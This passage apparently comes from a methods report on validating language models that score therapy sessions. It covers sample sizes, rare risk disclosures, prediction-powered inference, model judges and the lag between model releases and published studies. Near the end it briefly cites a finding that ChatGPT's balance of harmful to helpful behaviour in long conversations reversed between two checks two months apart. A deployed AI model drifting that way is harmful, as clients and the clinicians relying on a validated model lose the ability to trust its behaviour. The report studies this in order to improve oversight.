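Comparing a model with a second expert takes even more sessions. Suppose two supervisors agree on 88% of sessions, and the model agrees with a supervisor on 80%. If researchers measured the two rates on different sessions, they would need about 325 sessions for each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring both rates on the same sessions usually reduces the number needed, because a confusing session tends to lower both.

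Researchers also have to divide their experts' time between rating new sessions and rating the same sessions twice. Practice varies widely. In *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy* (Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014), all three coders rated 31 of the 148 sessions, and a single coder rated each of the rest. Under the trial protocol *Leveraging routine clinical materials and mobile technology to assess CBT fidelity*, raters would score 10% of the recordings and 10 to 15% of those would get a second rating, so only 10 to 15 of every 1,000 recordings would have two ratings.

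A clinic with time for 100 ratings of whole sessions could have two experts rate the same 50 sessions, or have 80 sessions rated once and 10 rated twice. The second plan gives 90 sessions for comparing the model with an expert, which reduces the margin of error from 11 points to 8 if agreement is 80%. But only 10 of those sessions can be used to measure how well the experts agree with each other, and the margin for that figure is about 25 points. Agreement between experts is the benchmark for the model's score, so the first plan is usually better for a new coding scheme. The second makes more sense if earlier research has already established how well similar experts agree.

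### Many ratings from few sessions

Pillai and colleagues calculated their supervisors' kappa of 0.71 from 600 pairs of ratings, which they state is more than the sample size needed to detect a kappa of at least 0.70. But the pairs come from only 10 sessions, each rated on 60 items. Standard sample-size calculations assume that ratings are independent, meaning that agreement on one item doesn't make agreement on the next more likely. Ratings from the same session seldom meet that assumption. If a client is hard to follow, for example, the supervisors may disagree about many items at once.

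Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (ratings per session − 1) × within-session correlation

The within-session correlation measures how much more alike two ratings from the same session are than two from different sessions. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent ratings would be equally informative. Pillai and colleagues do not report the correlation. If it was 0.05, which is low, the design effect was 1 + 59 × 0.05, or 3.95, and the 600 pairs were as informative as about 150 independent ones.

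The table shows the interval around the kappa of 0.71 for different correlations. The intervals are approximate and assume that each supervisor gave as many 1s as 0s.

| Within-session correlation | Design effect | Effective number of ratings | 95% confidence interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 3.95 | 152 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 12.8 | 47 | 0.51 to 0.91 |

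The 600 ratings, equivalent to 47 independent ones, are enough to establish that the two supervisors agreed far more than chance would predict. But even 600 independent ratings would be too few to establish that their kappa is at least 0.70. With an observed kappa of 0.71, it would take about 19,000 independent ratings for the interval to exclude values below 0.70.

Adding items to the scale would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.05, ten sessions can be equivalent to at most 200 independent ratings (10 / 0.05), however many items the supervisors score. Doubling the number of sessions to 20 would raise the effective number of independent ratings from about 150 to about 300.

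Assuming the same correlation, the adjustment would roughly double the width of the published interval for the model's balanced accuracy, from 0.70–0.74 to about 0.68–0.76.

Sessions can resemble one another too, particularly when the same therapist led them. If six therapists each contribute five sessions, and the correlation between sessions with the same therapist is 0.10, the design effect is 1.4. The 30 sessions then give about as much information as 21 independent ones. Adding sessions also can't make up for having only two supervisors if the clinic wants to know how well supervisors in general agree.

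Researchers who need labels for single utterances can sample them from many sessions. With a within-session correlation of 0.05, 600 utterances from 100 sessions, six from each, provide as much information as 480 independent ones, or about three times as much as 600 from 10 sessions. This takes longer because the coder has to read some of the surrounding talk in every session, but the extra time is probably well spent. Sampling a few items from each of many sessions is a much weaker option for scores of whole sessions, because the expert has to read the entire transcript however few items they score.

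Researchers who already have clustered data can account for the clustering in their analysis. Chen and colleagues' main analysis of about 119,000 client utterances used standard errors that account for similarity between utterances from the same session.

### Rare, serious content

Random samples contain few examples of rare events, including some that matter most. If 2% of sessions contain a disclosure of risk, such as talk of suicide, a random sample of 30 sessions has a 55% chance of containing none. A model that always missed such disclosures could then get a perfect score for detecting risk.

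The firefighter study had this problem with a less serious kind of content. In the four sessions that both assistants coded, they agreed on about 96% of 822 utterances. But neither recorded any of the behaviours that motivational interviewing discourages, such as confronting or warning the client, so the check cannot show whether they would have agreed about them. Those behaviours averaged only 0.6 per session across the study. Atkins and colleagues limited their analysis to the 12 codes that occurred in at least 2% of speaking turns. That is reasonable for a test of a new method, but a supervisor may particularly want to know about some of the codes they left out.

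To find 50 disclosures of risk, experts would have to review about 2,500 randomly chosen sessions if 2% of sessions contain one. Listening to 2,500 recordings of 50 minutes each takes over 2,000 hours and costs about $100,000 at the median psychologist's wage, not including the time needed to code them.

Even if a model misses none of 50 relevant cases, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. This figure comes from the rule of three, which approximates the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, when there are no misses, as 3 divided by the number of relevant cases. With no misses in 300 cases, the rate could still be about 1%, or 20 missed disclosures a year at a service whose clients make 2,000. Finding 300 cases by random sampling would take about 15,000 sessions. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, so 30 disclosures by one client, who tends to use the same words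 each time, provide much less evidence than 30 by different clients.

### Enriched samples and reweighting

The usual solution is an enriched sample, which deliberately includes more of the rare material than a random sample would. Chi and colleagues used one in their study of chatbot replies to Reddit posts. Few replies strongly endorsed the user's own view of events, so the researchers used scores from one model, Qwen, to select 60 replies ranging from low to high endorsement. Two clinically trained annotators then rated them without seeing the models' scores. The researchers state that the sample was meant to measure agreement, not to estimate how common endorsement is.

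Agreement may also be higher in an enriched sample than in ordinary material, because the scores are more spread out. To estimate how a model would perform in ordinary use, researchers must weight each item by how many ordinary items it represents.

Pillai and colleagues, for example, sorted pairs of feedback texts into three equal groups by similarity, then gave their experts 15 pairs from the least similar group, 10 from the middle group and 5 from the most similar. If the experts saw no difference in 3 of the 15, 4 of the 10 and 4 of the 5 (invented results), the raw rate would be 11 out of 30, or 37%. But each group makes up a third of all pairs, so the rate for feedback in general would be the average of 20%, 40% and 80%, or 47%. This correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few pairs now count for much more than others. The 30 weighted pairs give about as much precision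 as 25 equally weighted ones.

Expert review costs much more when a model's flags determine how sessions are sampled. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 sessions, and the model flags 300 for risk. Experts review all 300 flagged sessions and a random 300 of the other 9,700. They find disclosures in 135 of the flagged sessions and in 2 of the 300 unflagged sessions they reviewed.

The model found an estimated 68% of the disclosures. It found 135, and the sample of unflagged sessions contained 2 that it missed. Each session in that sample represents about 32 others like it, so the 2 missed disclosures stand for about 65, which brings the total to about 200. Dividing 135 by 137 would give 99%, which is too high because it ignores the sampling. The 68% estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just two sessions. The 95% confidence interval for missed disclosures runs from about 8 to 232, so the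 model could have found anywhere from 37% to 95% of the disclosures.

The experts can narrow that range only by reviewing more unflagged sessions, because they have already reviewed all the flagged ones. If they reviewed 1,500 unflagged sessions in total and found 10 disclosures, the estimate would be about the same, but the range would shrink to between 53% and 81%. The extra 1,200 sessions contain 1,000 hours of recordings.

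Experts can reduce that work by choosing which unflagged sessions to review without relying on the model. For example, they could review every unflagged session in which the therapist recorded a concern about risk, along with a random sample of the rest, and weight the two groups separately. A keyword search is less useful on its own. It will miss clients who never say "suicide" but say they are tired of being a burden, and the model is probably more likely to miss those clients too. If the experts reviewed only the sessions that the search found, they would overestimate how well the model detects risk.

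## Ways to make a few expert ratings go further

A clinic with 50 expert-rated sessions may have model ratings for a thousand more. The average of the expert ratings is more trustworthy but has a wide margin of error, while the model's average is precise but may be wrong. Statisticians have developed methods for combining the two. Other researchers use a second model to check the first, or save the experts for cases where the model's rating is uncertain.

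### Correcting the model's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the rated sessions to measure the model's average error, then remove that error from its average on the unrated sessions:

corrected average = model's average on unrated sessions + average of (expert rating − model rating) on rated sessions

Suppose a clinic wants to know how often its therapists set an agenda. The model finds an agenda in 80% of 1,000 sessions that experts haven't rated. In the 50 sessions they have rated, the model finds one in 78% and the experts in 70%. The model's figure for the rated sessions is 8 percentage points too high, so subtracting 8 from 80 gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

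The margin of error has one part for each set of sessions:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of expert–model differences / rated sessions + variance of model ratings / unrated sessions)

Suppose the model and the experts differ on 10 of the 50 sessions (20%). In seven, only the model finds an agenda, and in three, only the experts do. The corrected estimate then has a margin of about 12 points. The experts' 50 ratings alone would give 70% with a margin of 13 points, so adding a thousand model ratings narrows the margin by only about one point. The uncorrected 80% would have a margin of only 2.5 points, but it is probably wrong.

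A model that differed from the experts on only 5% of sessions would cut the margin to about 7 points. It would have to be a different model, because one whose rate is 8 points off must differ from the experts on at least 8% of sessions. Experts working without a model would need to rate about 180 sessions to get the same margin. The method removes a model's bias whether the model is good or bad, but it saves much expert time only when the model already agrees closely with the experts.

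#### How much expert time a model saves

*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by adjusting how much weight the model's ratings get. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores them. In the agenda example, the best weight is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 71% and a margin of 11 points.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), a paper on machine translation, shows that with the best weight, the combined estimate is in theory never less precise than the experts' ratings alone. Even a model whose scores correlate negatively with the experts' can help, because the weight can be negative. In practice, though, researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few expert ratings. By a rule of thumb in *No Free Lunch* (2025), the model helps only if the correlation exceeds about 0.28 with 30 rated sessions, or 0.21 with 50.

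According to Chen, Guo and Li (2026) in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, when unrated sessions far outnumber rated ones, the share of expert ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between model and expert ratings. The correlation in the agenda example is about 0.5, so the model saves about a quarter of the ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a model below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels.

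A model saves far fewer expert ratings when the label is rare. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the sessions that a label applies to and 90% of those it doesn't. If half the sessions contain an agenda, the model saves 64% of the expert ratings, by the formulas of Chen, Guo and Li. If 2% of sessions contain talk of suicide, a model with the same accuracy saves only 12%, because most of its flags are false alarms.

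#### Two conditions, and a study that may not meet them

The rated sessions must be a random sample from the same population as the unrated ones, and the model must be independent of both sets. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states the same two assumptions for simulated survey answers. If supervisors rated only sessions with clear recordings, the correction would be too small for sessions with muffled recordings. If researchers chose a prompt because it did well on the rated sessions, its errors on those sessions would understate its errors on the rest.

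Pillai and colleagues used prediction-powered inference to estimate average fidelity across the 288 CBT sessions that their supervisors had not rated. They say the 30 rated sessions were "sampled" from the 318 recordings but don't say whether the sampling was random. They also used those 30 sessions to choose among 45 set-ups, which violates the method's independence condition.

The size of the correction influenced their choice of set-up. It was −0.01 for the Qwen set-up they preferred, so the supervisors' average was one percentage point below the model's. The larger Gemma model needed corrections of −0.08 to −0.12 even in its better versions. But the smallest correction among many set-ups is probably due partly to luck, as is the best accuracy score. Suppose the gap between model and supervisor typically varies by 15 points from session to session. The average gap over 30 sessions then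 has a standard error of about 3 points, so a set-up that really overrates therapists by 5 points could appear to overrate them by 1.

A model can make many errors and still need almost no correction, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model that wrongly credits a therapist on 100 items and wrongly faults one on another 100 needs no correction. So a correction near zero doesn't show that the model's clinical reasoning closely matches the experts', although Pillai and colleagues interpret it that way. A small average bias is still useful to a clinic that plans to use the scores uncorrected, but it is a poor reason to choose a model for prediction-powered inference, which removes the bias anyway.

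Correlation matters more for that purpose. Qwen's labels had a correlation of 0.45 with the supervisors' labels. The square of that is 0.20, the bottom of Arawjo's range. Even with the best weight, the 30 rated sessions would be only as informative as about 37. Gemma's best set-up, with a correlation of 0.51, would have raised that to about 39. These figures are rough because the correlations are for single items, whereas an average across sessions depends on how well the session scores match.

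Researchers who need the same sessions both to choose a set-up and to correct for its errors can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They could divide the 30 sessions into ten groups of three, choose a set-up using 27 sessions, measure its errors on the other three, and repeat this for each group. This way, they never test a set-up on the sessions they used to choose it. In simulations, the method gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than setting aside half of the labelled data for training.

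Neither version can correct the experts' own mistakes, such as the low scores that the supervisors probably gave for social skills training before the manual called for it.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that rates another model's output in place of a person. A clinic could use one to check whether the transcript supports each sentence of a session note. However, the recent mental health studies mostly had judges rate replies to clients, written by chatbots or therapists. They show how closely a judge's ratings of these replies match clinicians' ratings, but not whether a judge would detect that a note misreads a session.

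In *Beyond Empathy*, Hu, Si and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the counselling model PsyLLM and six other systems. Across 500 replies, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.605 with those of clinically trained experts. The correlation was lowest for safety and boundaries, at 0.441. If these rank correlations behave like ordinary correlations, using the judge would reduce the number of expert ratings needed by a little over a third overall, but by only about a fifth for safety and boundaries.

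The judge did better on averages than on single replies. It ranked the seven systems in the same order as five experts did. But the systems differed greatly in quality, which makes them easier to rank and raises the correlation across replies. Comparing two good systems, as a clinic might want to do, would be harder for a judge.

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by GPT-5.2 with what therapists had said in sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy. Ten licensed clinicians and a graduate student rated 10 pairs of replies without knowing the source of each reply. On a seven-point scale, they gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 and the therapists 3.52. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as an automated judge, gave averages of 6.65 and 4.47. Its scores were 1.35 points too high for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 too high for the therapists, so subtracting the same amount from every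 score would not correct them.

Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable for relative comparisons, because its rank correlations with the experts were between 0.72 and 0.86 on the four rated qualities. But the ten pairs contain only 20 replies, and the experts strongly preferred the half written by GPT-5.2. If they had rated every GPT-5.2 reply above every therapist reply, a judge that gave all the GPT-5.2 replies one score and all the therapist replies a lower one would have had a rank correlation of 0.87. The published correlations are therefore weak evidence that the judge could tell a good reply from a bad one from the same source. GPT-5.2's replies were also nearly three times as long as the therapists', and the researchers acknowledge that length may have affected the ratings.

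*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a paper on chatbots in general, warned that changing the judge model would probably shift absolute scores more than choices between pairs. Pairwise choices can still mislead. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) had six licensed clinicians compare 100 pairs of replies to Reddit posts, one by a standard model and one by a version trained on therapeutic criteria. Leaving out ties, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time, while a typical clinician agreed with the majority of the others 65.5% of the time.

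GPT-5's kappa as a judge was zero because it chose the trained model every time. The published figures imply that the clinicians preferred the standard model in about 27 of the 91 untied pairs, and GPT-5 missed all of them. Its choices did vary on safety, where it agreed with the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a typical clinician.

Some medical studies test tasks closer to checking a session note. Genovese and colleagues' review describes VeriFact, a system that compares statements in hospital summaries with the patient's record. Its verdicts matched clinicians' on 92.7% of sentences. The clinicians had spent 1,618 hours producing theirs, which suggests how much time such a judge could save. But VeriFact often marked true statements by doctors as unsupported, because the doctors knew things that were not in the record. In another study in the review, five models judging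 medical answers were much less accurate about missing content (68% on average) than about whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus (98%). If that holds for therapy notes, a judge will help least with omissions, which already take reviewers the most work to find.

#### Shared errors and calibration

Using a language model as a judge can be circular, because the judge and the model it rates have learned from similar text and may make the same mistakes. A model that reads "It's fine. I don't think anyone noticed" as rejection may well approve the note "Client feels rejected by the group." Genovese and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 rated summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones, even when human judges preferred the human versions.

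The link was even closer in the study by Beikzadeh and colleagues, where GPT-5, playing various patients, ranked the replies used to train the new model and later judged the result. It preferred the trained model to the standard one in almost every comparison. The clinicians also preferred the trained model, but GPT-5 greatly overestimated how often the training had helped.

Using models from different companies as judges may reduce favouritism towards a particular model, but their errors may still not be independent. Models can agree with one another more than with people, as GPT-4 and Llama did on the community conversations about vaccines. Pillai and colleagues had two models from different families compare the same kinds of feedback that their clinicians compared. On which version was more actionable, the models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.15 among the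 clinicians. The models may have applied the criterion more consistently, or they may have shared a preference that the clinicians didn't have.

Researchers can answer much of the objection by calibrating the judge on expert ratings. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the sentences in a large set of notes. On a random 100 of those sentences, it accepts 95 and the experts accept 85. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10-point difference from the judge's overall rate, giving a corrected figure of 85%. The correction works even if the judge has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the notes, because their shared errors appear in the difference between the judge and the experts. The experts must rate the sentences before seeing the judge's verdicts, or anchoring could hide the errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that builds the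 judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and can allow for a judge that does better on some kinds of output than others.

Calibration corrects an average but doesn't identify which of the unchecked sentences are wrong. It also doesn't help when the judge's verdicts are uninformative. GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians on overall preference 70% of the time, but it gave the same verdict for every pair. Its verdicts therefore couldn't show which pairs the clinicians would decide differently, and using them would not have reduced the number of expert ratings needed.

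Judge scores still need calibration when the judge agrees closely with humans. In simulations, Arawjo ran statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. A plausible reason is that an accurate judge's scores contain little noise, so even a slight bias towards one group becomes statistically significant.

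### Sending only the uncertain cases to experts

A clinic that needs every label to be right, not just the average, could have experts review the cases where the model's label is uncertain. These might be cases where the label changes when the model is run again, or where several models give different labels. This uses expert time well if errors are concentrated in those cases, but the experts never see wrong labels that appear certain.

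A clinic that sends experts only the unstable labels, those that change between runs of the model, could miss many errors. In the data that Pillai and colleagues collected, three runs gave the same answer for 90.1% of labels, so the experts would review about 100 of every 1,000. If supervisors would give a 1 to three-quarters of the items, a kappa of 0.46 implies that the model differs from them on about 200 of every 1,000 labels. At least half of those 200 must be among the stable labels, because only about 100 labels are unstable. If half of the unstable labels are wrong, the experts will correct 50 errors and the other 150 will go unreviewed.

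Pillai and colleagues suggest using their scores to screen sessions before supervisors spend time on them. But a model can repeat the same mistake on every run. If supervisors reviewed only the low-scoring sessions, they would miss whole groups of sessions that the model consistently overrated, such as one therapist's weak sessions.

Cases that are hard for a model often divide experts too, as Nakamura and colleagues found with political texts. Beikzadeh and colleagues found that GPT-5 was generally most accurate where the clinicians were closest to unanimous. A clinic that sends its hardest cases to one supervisor may therefore be replacing the model's guess with one side of a real disagreement among experts. Having two supervisors rate these cases independently would be better, though it would use up some of the time saved.

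Experts also have to check a random sample of the cases the model was sure about, to find out how many confident errors remain. They can then use that sample to correct the overall average. Suppose the model finds an agenda in 80% of 1,000 sessions and is unsure about 100 of them. Experts review those 100 and find that the model's rate there is 30 points too high. They then review a random sample of the other 900 and find that the rate there is only 3 points too high. The overall correction is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 3, or 5.7 points, which lowers the estimate to about 74%. Applying the 30-point correction to all the sessions would have wrongly lowered it to 50%.

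## Why validation falls behind the models

An accuracy estimate applies only to the model that experts checked. AI companies replace their models within months, while recording therapy sessions, having experts rate them and publishing the results can take years. Clinics therefore often have to make decisions about a current model using studies of its predecessors.

### How far behind the research is

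A study's evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model it names and its own publication. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured this lag across medicine in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They found 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and could calculate a lag for 5,775 of them. The mean lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

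Some of that rise comes from the models ageing. If a developer stops updating a model and researchers keep studying it, the lag grows by one quarter every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. They did move to newer models, but too slowly to keep the lag constant.

Only 296 records (2.5%) had what the researchers call a trial-grade design, meaning randomised, controlled or prospective, and 84 of those were randomised controlled trials. The share was highest for summaries of medical conversations, the subject closest to therapy notes, but that was only five of 54 records (9.26%).

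### Slow research or the choice of model

Randomised trials lagged furthest behind among the empirical designs. After adjustment for publication date, their models were a median of 4.62 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because 62% of the trials studied a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no more than other designs.

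However, a discontinued model family may have been current when the trial began. The researchers count a family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024. A team that started a two-year trial of GPT-3.5 in mid-2023 and published it in 2025 would count as having studied a discontinued family, even if GPT-3.5 was a reasonable choice at the start.

The comparison among model families still in development is also weak. It includes only 22 trials, and the way the researchers calculated lag could hide a delay in any of them. They assigned each study the newest release of the named family available when the study appeared. Suppose a team tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and published in the third quarter of 2025. The study would count as a test of GPT-4.1, released one quarter earlier, although the model it tested was ten quarters old. Any two studies that name only GPT-4 and appear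 in the same quarter get the same lag, however long each took. Finding no difference in lag between study designs is therefore poor evidence that trials are not slow.

Other rules probably exaggerate the lag. The published search patterns count any mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, a model last updated in early 2023, although ChatGPT has since run on much newer models. Even "ChatGPT-4o" would match the pattern for GPT-3.5 and not the one for GPT-4. The list of releases also stops at the end of 2025. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) notes that DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, but a study of that model published in June 2026 would count as a test of one from early 2025.

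Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that with 22 trials they could detect only large differences, and they do not rule out an effect of research timelines. A better test would compare the model used in each trial with the models available when that trial began.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) come closer to that test with papers from several fields. They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and compared each paper's model with the best one available at the time of testing. Most papers do not give that date, so the researchers assumed it was 180 days before publication. Under that assumption, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one. In the 746 papers that stated a date and had a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

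Some of the gap already existed on the day of testing, so that part comes from the choice of model, not from peer review. Researchers may have made that choice because of cost or access. Gringras and Salahshoor say they cannot tell from their data how much publication delay adds to the gap.

Iacono's audit suggests that journal publication adds a lot to the delay. In 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, the newest named model was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. These figures are rough, because Iacono selected the studies for variety and coded them alone. The choice of model also mattered, since three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested models that were 455 to 722 days old. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a newer version, but only three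 studies clearly reran part of their evaluation on a successor.

### When the tested model disappears

A superseded model may still be available, but once a company retires a model that only it can run, nobody can repeat a study that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers (*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, 2026). In 41.6% of the mentions, the company had retired the model by the time the paper was published or was due to retire it within two years of publication.

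Only 2.9% of the mentions concerned models that had already been retired, so most papers described a model that was still available at publication. Retirement becomes a problem later, when other researchers want to repeat the work or a clinic wants to test the same model on its own sessions. The denominator of the 41.6% figure includes open-weight models, which have no retirement date because anyone can download and keep their files. Among commercial models with a traceable version, the share was about 54%.

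A model can be retired days after a journal publishes a study of it. Kumar and colleagues posted a preprint of their study of empathic communication in June 2025, and the journal version appeared on 11 February 2026. Eight days later, Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three models they had tested, according to the retirement dates that Wolfrath and colleagues compiled.

The main results came from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March. That model was two to three months old when the preprint appeared and more than ten months old when the journal version did. By then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models. Most of the lag here came from the wait for journal publication.

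The study's conclusion that models are nearly as reliable as experts depends on which models were tested, but its finding that experts agree more about visible behaviour than about inferred understanding does not. Iacono separates the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim, meaning how far the claim still holds after the models change. Researchers can still compare a current model's ratings with the experts' ratings, but they can no longer ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate a new conversation.

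### A timeline for a therapy study

A study of therapy sessions has more stages than a study of public conversations. The illustrative timeline below uses the 24-week length of the main trial behind Pillai and colleagues' work and the 180 days that Gringras and Salahshoor use as a typical time from submission to publication. The other durations are assumptions.

| Stage | Months | Months since the start |
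|---|---|---|
| Obtaining ethics approval | 3 | 3 |
| Recruiting clients and recording sessions | 6 | 9 |
| Transcribing sessions and removing identifiers | 1 | 10 |
| Training experts and rating sessions | 3 | 13 |
| Running the model | 1 | 14 |
| Analysing results and writing the paper | 3 | 17 |
| Peer review and publication | 6 | 23 |

If researchers choose a newly released model when they apply for ethics approval, it will be 23 months old at publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that developers replace a model family every six to nine months, so two or three newer generations may be available by then. If the researchers instead choose the model once the expert ratings are ready, it can be as little as 10 months old at publication. Posting a preprint before peer review would cut that to four months.

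Researchers can wait to choose a model because experts can rate a session without one. Pillai and colleagues used recordings from clinical trials but tested models from 2026, the year their paper appeared. Researchers have less freedom to wait in a trial of feedback to therapists, because the model has to produce feedback from the first session. They may also have to state in an ethics application where the transcripts will go. If they name one company's service, switching to another could require a new approval.

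### Why groups cannot share a test set

Much of this work would be unnecessary if one group could rate a set of sessions and let everyone test new models on it, but therapy transcripts are usually too private to share. Pillai and colleagues say they cannot release theirs. They plan to publish their code and some invented transcripts in the same format, which would let others run the software but not measure its accuracy on real sessions.

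Each group therefore has to obtain its own approval, recordings and expert ratings. If ten groups each rate 30 sessions, they produce 300 rated sessions, but no two groups test their models on the same ones. Suppose an older model agrees with one group's experts on 75% of their 30 sessions, and a newer model agrees with another group's experts on 85% of theirs. The margin of error for that difference is about 20 percentage points, even before allowing for differences between the groups' clients and experts, so the newer model may be much better or no better at all.

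Privacy also limits which models a group can test. Pillai and colleagues used only models they could run locally, and they note that the strongest proprietary models might give different results. A clinic that is allowed to use a proprietary model may find no study of that model on comparable sessions.

Groups could share results instead of transcripts. An outside team could develop its software using the invented transcripts and send it to the group that holds the real ones, which would run it and return only the scores. Someone would have to pay for that group's time. The group would also need to limit how often each team could submit, because a team that kept adjusting its prompt in response to the scores would tune it to the hidden sessions.

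### Whether a newer model inherits the older one's validation

A clinic could try to avoid the delay with a simple argument. Experts have shown that the older model is accurate enough, and the newer one is more capable, so the newer one must be accurate enough too. The argument depends on three premises:

- The newer model is better at this task, not just better in general.
- Its improvement on average does not come with new errors that matter to the clinic.
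- The prompt, pass marks and corrections that suited the older model also suit the newer one.

#### Better in general and better at this task

Newer models are usually more capable, including in health. Iacono cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a professional health benchmark. In therapy research, Chen and colleagues got closer agreement with their student raters on emotions by switching to a newer model. It is therefore reasonable to expect an upgrade to help.

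However, a model's general ranking does not show how well it follows a particular coding scheme. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) describes a test of three models on coding research papers. GPT-4o-mini, the smallest, agreed with the human coders more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The test used only 26 papers, so the order might change with more. But a team that picked the model with the highest general ranking might have chosen a worse coder for that task.

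#### New errors behind a better average

A newer model can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes that the older one didn't. Suppose an older model labels 800 of 1,000 utterances correctly and a newer one labels 850 correctly. The newer model might have corrected 50 errors and made no new ones, or it might have corrected 90 and made 40 new ones. If several of those 40 concern suicide risk, the clinic may be worse off with the newer model.

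Such errors can be hard to predict without checking the answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined whether signals such as changes in the probabilities a model assigns to its words could predict which programming problems a new version would get wrong after the old version had got them right. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, one signal scored 0.80 for an update of Qwen, and another scored 0.52 for an update of Llama. A clinic can't count on such a signal to find the therapy sessions that an upgraded model interprets worse than the old one did.

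#### The same prompt with a different model

Pillai and colleagues' results are strong evidence against assuming that a prompt and its corrections carry over from one model to another. Their larger Gemma model reached a slightly higher kappa than the smaller Qwen model they preferred, but even its better versions scored 8 to 12 percentage points too high on average, compared with about 1 point for Qwen.

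Suppose a clinic requires therapists to score at least 70%, and supervisors would give one therapist 65%. With these average errors, Qwen would give that therapist about 66% and Gemma between 73% and 77%. Switching from Qwen to Gemma, which has the higher kappa, would turn the therapist's fail into a pass.

This comparison shows that higher agreement does not always come with lower bias. But Qwen and Gemma come from different companies and are not successive versions of one model, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how often an upgrade introduces a bias.

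The same study also tested a smaller and a larger Gemma model. When the prompt asked for a score before the evidence, the larger model had lower balanced accuracy in all five ways of dividing the scale (0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for the smaller model). When the prompt asked for evidence first, the larger model did better in four of the five. A clinic that had validated the smaller model with the score-first prompt and then switched to the larger one would probably have lost accuracy without realising that the prompt was the cause.

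#### Changes behind an unchanged name

A clinic's model can change without the clinic deciding to upgrade. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from "product drift", in which it replaces or removes the model behind a name. A clinic can't detect either kind of drift from an old validation result. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the system described in an evaluation document may not be the one users receive.

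Such changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Their study tested the chatbot's own behaviour rather than its ratings of therapy, but it shows that a clinic can't identify the model it validated by product name alone.

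Many model changes make little difference. During one study of software development, *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), ChatGPT moved from version 5.1 to 5.2. The researchers had human ratings to compare with both versions' ratings, so they could check whether the change mattered. They saw no systematic difference, though the newer version had rated only 43 items.

The argument for inheritance gives a clinic good reason to try a newer model, but not to skip checking it. The clinic can reuse the coding scheme and the experts' ratings, but not the old model's error rate, pass mark or bias correction.

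The same caution applies to reports that older models failed. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. If a clinic reads that "AI" cannot score empathy, it should check which model failed before ruling out a current one.

### Rerunning a locked set of sessions

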